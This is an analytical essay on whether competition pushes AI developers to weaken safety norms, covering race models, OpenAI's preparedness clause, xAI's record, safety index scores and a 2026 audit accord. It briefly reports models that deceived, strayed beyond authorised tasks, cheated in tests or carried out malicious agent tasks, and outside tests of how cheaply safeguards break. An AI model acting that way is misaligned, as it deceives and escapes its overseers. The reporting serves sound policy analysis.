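Suppose two developers earn 10 each if both keep strict safeguards and 4 each if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns nothing. Each does better by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 4. With a penalty of 3 for dropping safeguards, a developer does better by keeping them if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to keep them too. If the penalty is above 4, it does better by keeping them whatever its rival does.

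Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them amount to changing the numbers in this example. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose little if they alone are careful, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if they all cheat. Askell and colleagues use these conditions to explain why drug companies, which also profit from being first, have not raced to the bottom. Regulation, lawsuits and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

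Some critics doubt that the incentives are this bad. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to build artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example before the penalty. It argues that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that accepted this would keep its safeguards out of self-interest, but its rival would have to accept it too.

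Competition can also benefit the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts the companies but mostly helps their customers. Competition to reduce over-refusals is similar. Nobody becomes less safe if Anthropic has to answer more harmless questions about cancer because a rival already does.

### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

Some developers' own rules account for the possibility of a race. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

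OpenAI has said that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting them, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

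How much OpenAI's refusals protect people depends on how many people use a rival's less restricted model. If that model already gives dangerous help to everyone who wants it, the refusals may protect few people. But suppose 1,000 people want help with a weapon, and only 100 would think of trying the rival. If the other 900 would ask ChatGPT, relaxing its safeguards could increase the number who get help from 100 to 1,000.

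Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its main weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions have been met. The requirement to stay more careful than the rival also sets no fixed minimum, because OpenAI could relax its rules again if the rival became even less careful. The public announcement is the most useful condition, since it would let outsiders see when the clause is used and debate it.

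Grok's jokes and erotica would not trigger this clause, because neither makes Grok a high-risk system as OpenAI defines it. A very capable model that helped people grow pathogens might trigger it. Uncensored models are therefore more relevant here than Grok's "Unhinged" mode, though a small firm that sells an altered version of someone else's model may not count as a leading developer.

### Testing and published reports

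xAI has been a poor example to other developers on reporting. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline, as TechCrunch reported at the time, and published the final version in August. Meanwhile it released Grok 4 in July without a report on its safety tests, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism suggests that the norm still meant something to xAI's competitors.

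Seven experts graded nine companies for the latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found that xAI had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but had no procedure linking a breach to release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

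The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which scores companies from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), can show whether others did the same.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

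xAI's score almost halved in a year, while all six of the others rose slightly. If xAI's example had been contagious, at least some of them should have fallen. The picture is less encouraging over the most recent six months, when OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also dropped to a lower letter grade. The institute has added new indicators too, so small changes in score may mean little.

The grades are partly subjective. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers may have missed some of its practices. DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer, scored even lower than xAI, though neither markets itself as edgy. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight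 models, whose buyers can add their own safety controls.

Testing before release has a mixed record. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to Fortune, OpenAI's new framework also changed testing for disinformation risk from mandatory to voluntary.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

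OpenAI's decision to wait is the best recent example of a large developer putting test results ahead of a release date. Commercial incentives made the decision easier, because businesses would not want a deceptive agent either. It therefore does not show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that its customers liked.

The American government has also begun to intervene before models are released. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. Anthropic had received a similar directive about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such pressure can keep testing going even if competition makes companies less willing to wait.

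### Help with weapons and cyberattacks

No large developer, including xAI, advertises help with weapons. Safety norms can still weaken in practice, and in xAI's own tests, Grok 4.20 carried out openly malicious tasks as an agent more often than Grok 4.1 did.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave Fable 5 strict filters. It later let through more health questions, but Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. If competition from looser models had been eroding this norm, a company with so many annoyed customers should have been among the first to weaken those safeguards.

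*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in an outside test of whether models could be made to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. Edgy marketing cannot explain Gemini's result, but lower spending on this kind of defence might. The Claude and GPT results also show that a company can protect its model against attackers and still compete at the front of the industry.

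### Minors and real people

Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI have all tightened their rules for minors since 2025. Such rules often work badly, as testers of Grok's Kids Mode and OpenAI's teen version found. But the companies have raised their standards and failed to meet them, rather than lowering them to match a rival.

Much of the pressure on companies to protect users has come from lawsuits, and more are coming. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The states modelled their case on New Mexico's consumer-protection suit against Meta. If they win, other companies will have a better idea of how much weak protections could cost them.

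xAI broke the norm against sexual imitations of real people more openly than any other large developer. Its main rivals did not respond by offering tools to undress people in photographs, even though Grok was gaining users at the time. X itself withdrew the public version within weeks, and the EU has since banned nudification tools. Meta's assistant Muse, with its "fictional" copy of a real performer, is the nearest thing to an exception, but there Meta had kept the rule and applied it badly.

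### Safety as a selling point

The market also gives some companies a reason to be stricter. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and its web traffic still grew much faster than Grok's. Even Meta advertises Muse as safe.

However, buyers cannot easily tell a safe model from one whose maker merely talks about safety. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that customers who lack this information cannot reward the safer product. The Future of Life Institute found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring than their companies' conduct. Competition over safety could therefore improve companies' advertising more than their models unless outsiders test the claims.

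### The race for capability

The clearest retreat from a safety commitment came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. That decision had little to do with edgy products. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and some of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors do. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

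Armstrong and colleagues' model explains this far better than it explains Spicy mode. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1. A promise to stop alone therefore puts a company at a greater disadvantage when several rivals are close enough to overtake it. For Anthropic these rivals are mainly OpenAI and Google, which sell capable models to many of the same customers, so Grok's flirting with users doesn't affect that disadvantage.

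Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they support having the option to slow or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause too. But all three would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on identical terms that others could verify. The companies have not settled what would start or end a pause. Each fears becoming like the developer in the earlier example that keeps its safeguards and earns nothing.

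The norm against military work is another that weakened for reasons unrelated to edginess. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Government contracts are a simpler explanation for this than the industry adopting xAI's standards. Even in a close race, though, a company will sometimes lose business to keep a limit. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

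xAI competes in the capability race too, and a careless developer with a lot of computing power can make others hurry. It would do so just as much with a polite chatbot.

### Are looser speech rules a safety problem at all?

Many defenders of less restricted models deny that these models erode safety. Alignment, in the usual sense, means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends. If a company wants its chatbot to swear and the chatbot swears, the model is aligned. On this view, rules about jokes, erotica and politics are product decisions, like a cinema's choice of films. A polite agent that secretly deletes a colleague's files is a much worse failure than a rude one that does its job honestly.

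This objection holds for much edgy content. An adult who asks for a crude joke or a sex scene between fictional characters puts nobody else at risk, and a developer that allows it breaks none of the five norms. Treating every loosened rule as a safety lapse even helps the people who sell uncensored models, because it makes refusing to write a kidnapping plot sound like the same policy as refusing to help a poisoner.

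But the objection assumes that the developer gets only the looseness it wanted. xAI did not intend Grok to praise Hitler, so that was an alignment failure even by the narrow definition. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in others, gives another reason for caution, although nobody has shown that training a model to be rude has this effect. The narrow definition also leaves out third parties, whom a model can harm while doing what the user and the developer want.

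Edgy products and weak safeguards may also share a cause in how the company is run. Keeping a loose model within its remaining limits takes testers, filters and people who can delay a launch. xAI had few safety staff in 2025 while it was adding sexual companions and image tools, and the same shortage would weaken its defences against cyberattacks. If the shortage explains the weak safeguards, the edgy product did not cause them, and making Grok polite would not fix them. This is the most worrying part of xAI's record, more so than what Grok says.

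### What could hold a norm in place

Norms last longer when companies face consequences for breaking them. Askell and colleagues compare two attempts at self-regulation. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear programme and can impose real penalties. Nuclear companies also have an obvious common interest, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

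The White House is trying something closer to the chemical industry's approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on outside audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold an independent board committee meeting by then.

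External audits could change SpaceX more than its rivals, because it starts from a failing grade and reviewers could find no meaningful safety team. Rivals could also trust SpaceX a little more if an outsider had checked its work, which would make keeping their own safeguards less risky. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls address dangerous behaviour by models, such as gaining access to computer systems in "unexpected ways". The agreed timetable does not mention sexual images or children, so the audits may leave Grok's best-known failures to courts and regulators.

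The audits could also create a new race to the bottom, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that asks few questions. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that without rules for the profession, careless firms could undercut careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and could profit from stricter requirements, but the conflict of interest they describe is real, and rules on auditors' qualifications and independence would reduce it.

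A government body could check the auditors if it were independent itself. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to report informally to one of its own offices. This raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the centre were not independent, a company on good terms with the administration might expect gentler treatment than its rivals, who would have less reason to trust the results.

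Publishing the audits would help, because customers, insurers and investors could act on a bad result even if the government did not. Companies could leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is more dangerous when rivals know how capable the others are. The model does not cover reports on how careful rivals are, which Askell and colleagues think would build trust.

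The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for finishing the audits. SpaceX could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it released several new versions of Grok before the first audit was complete.
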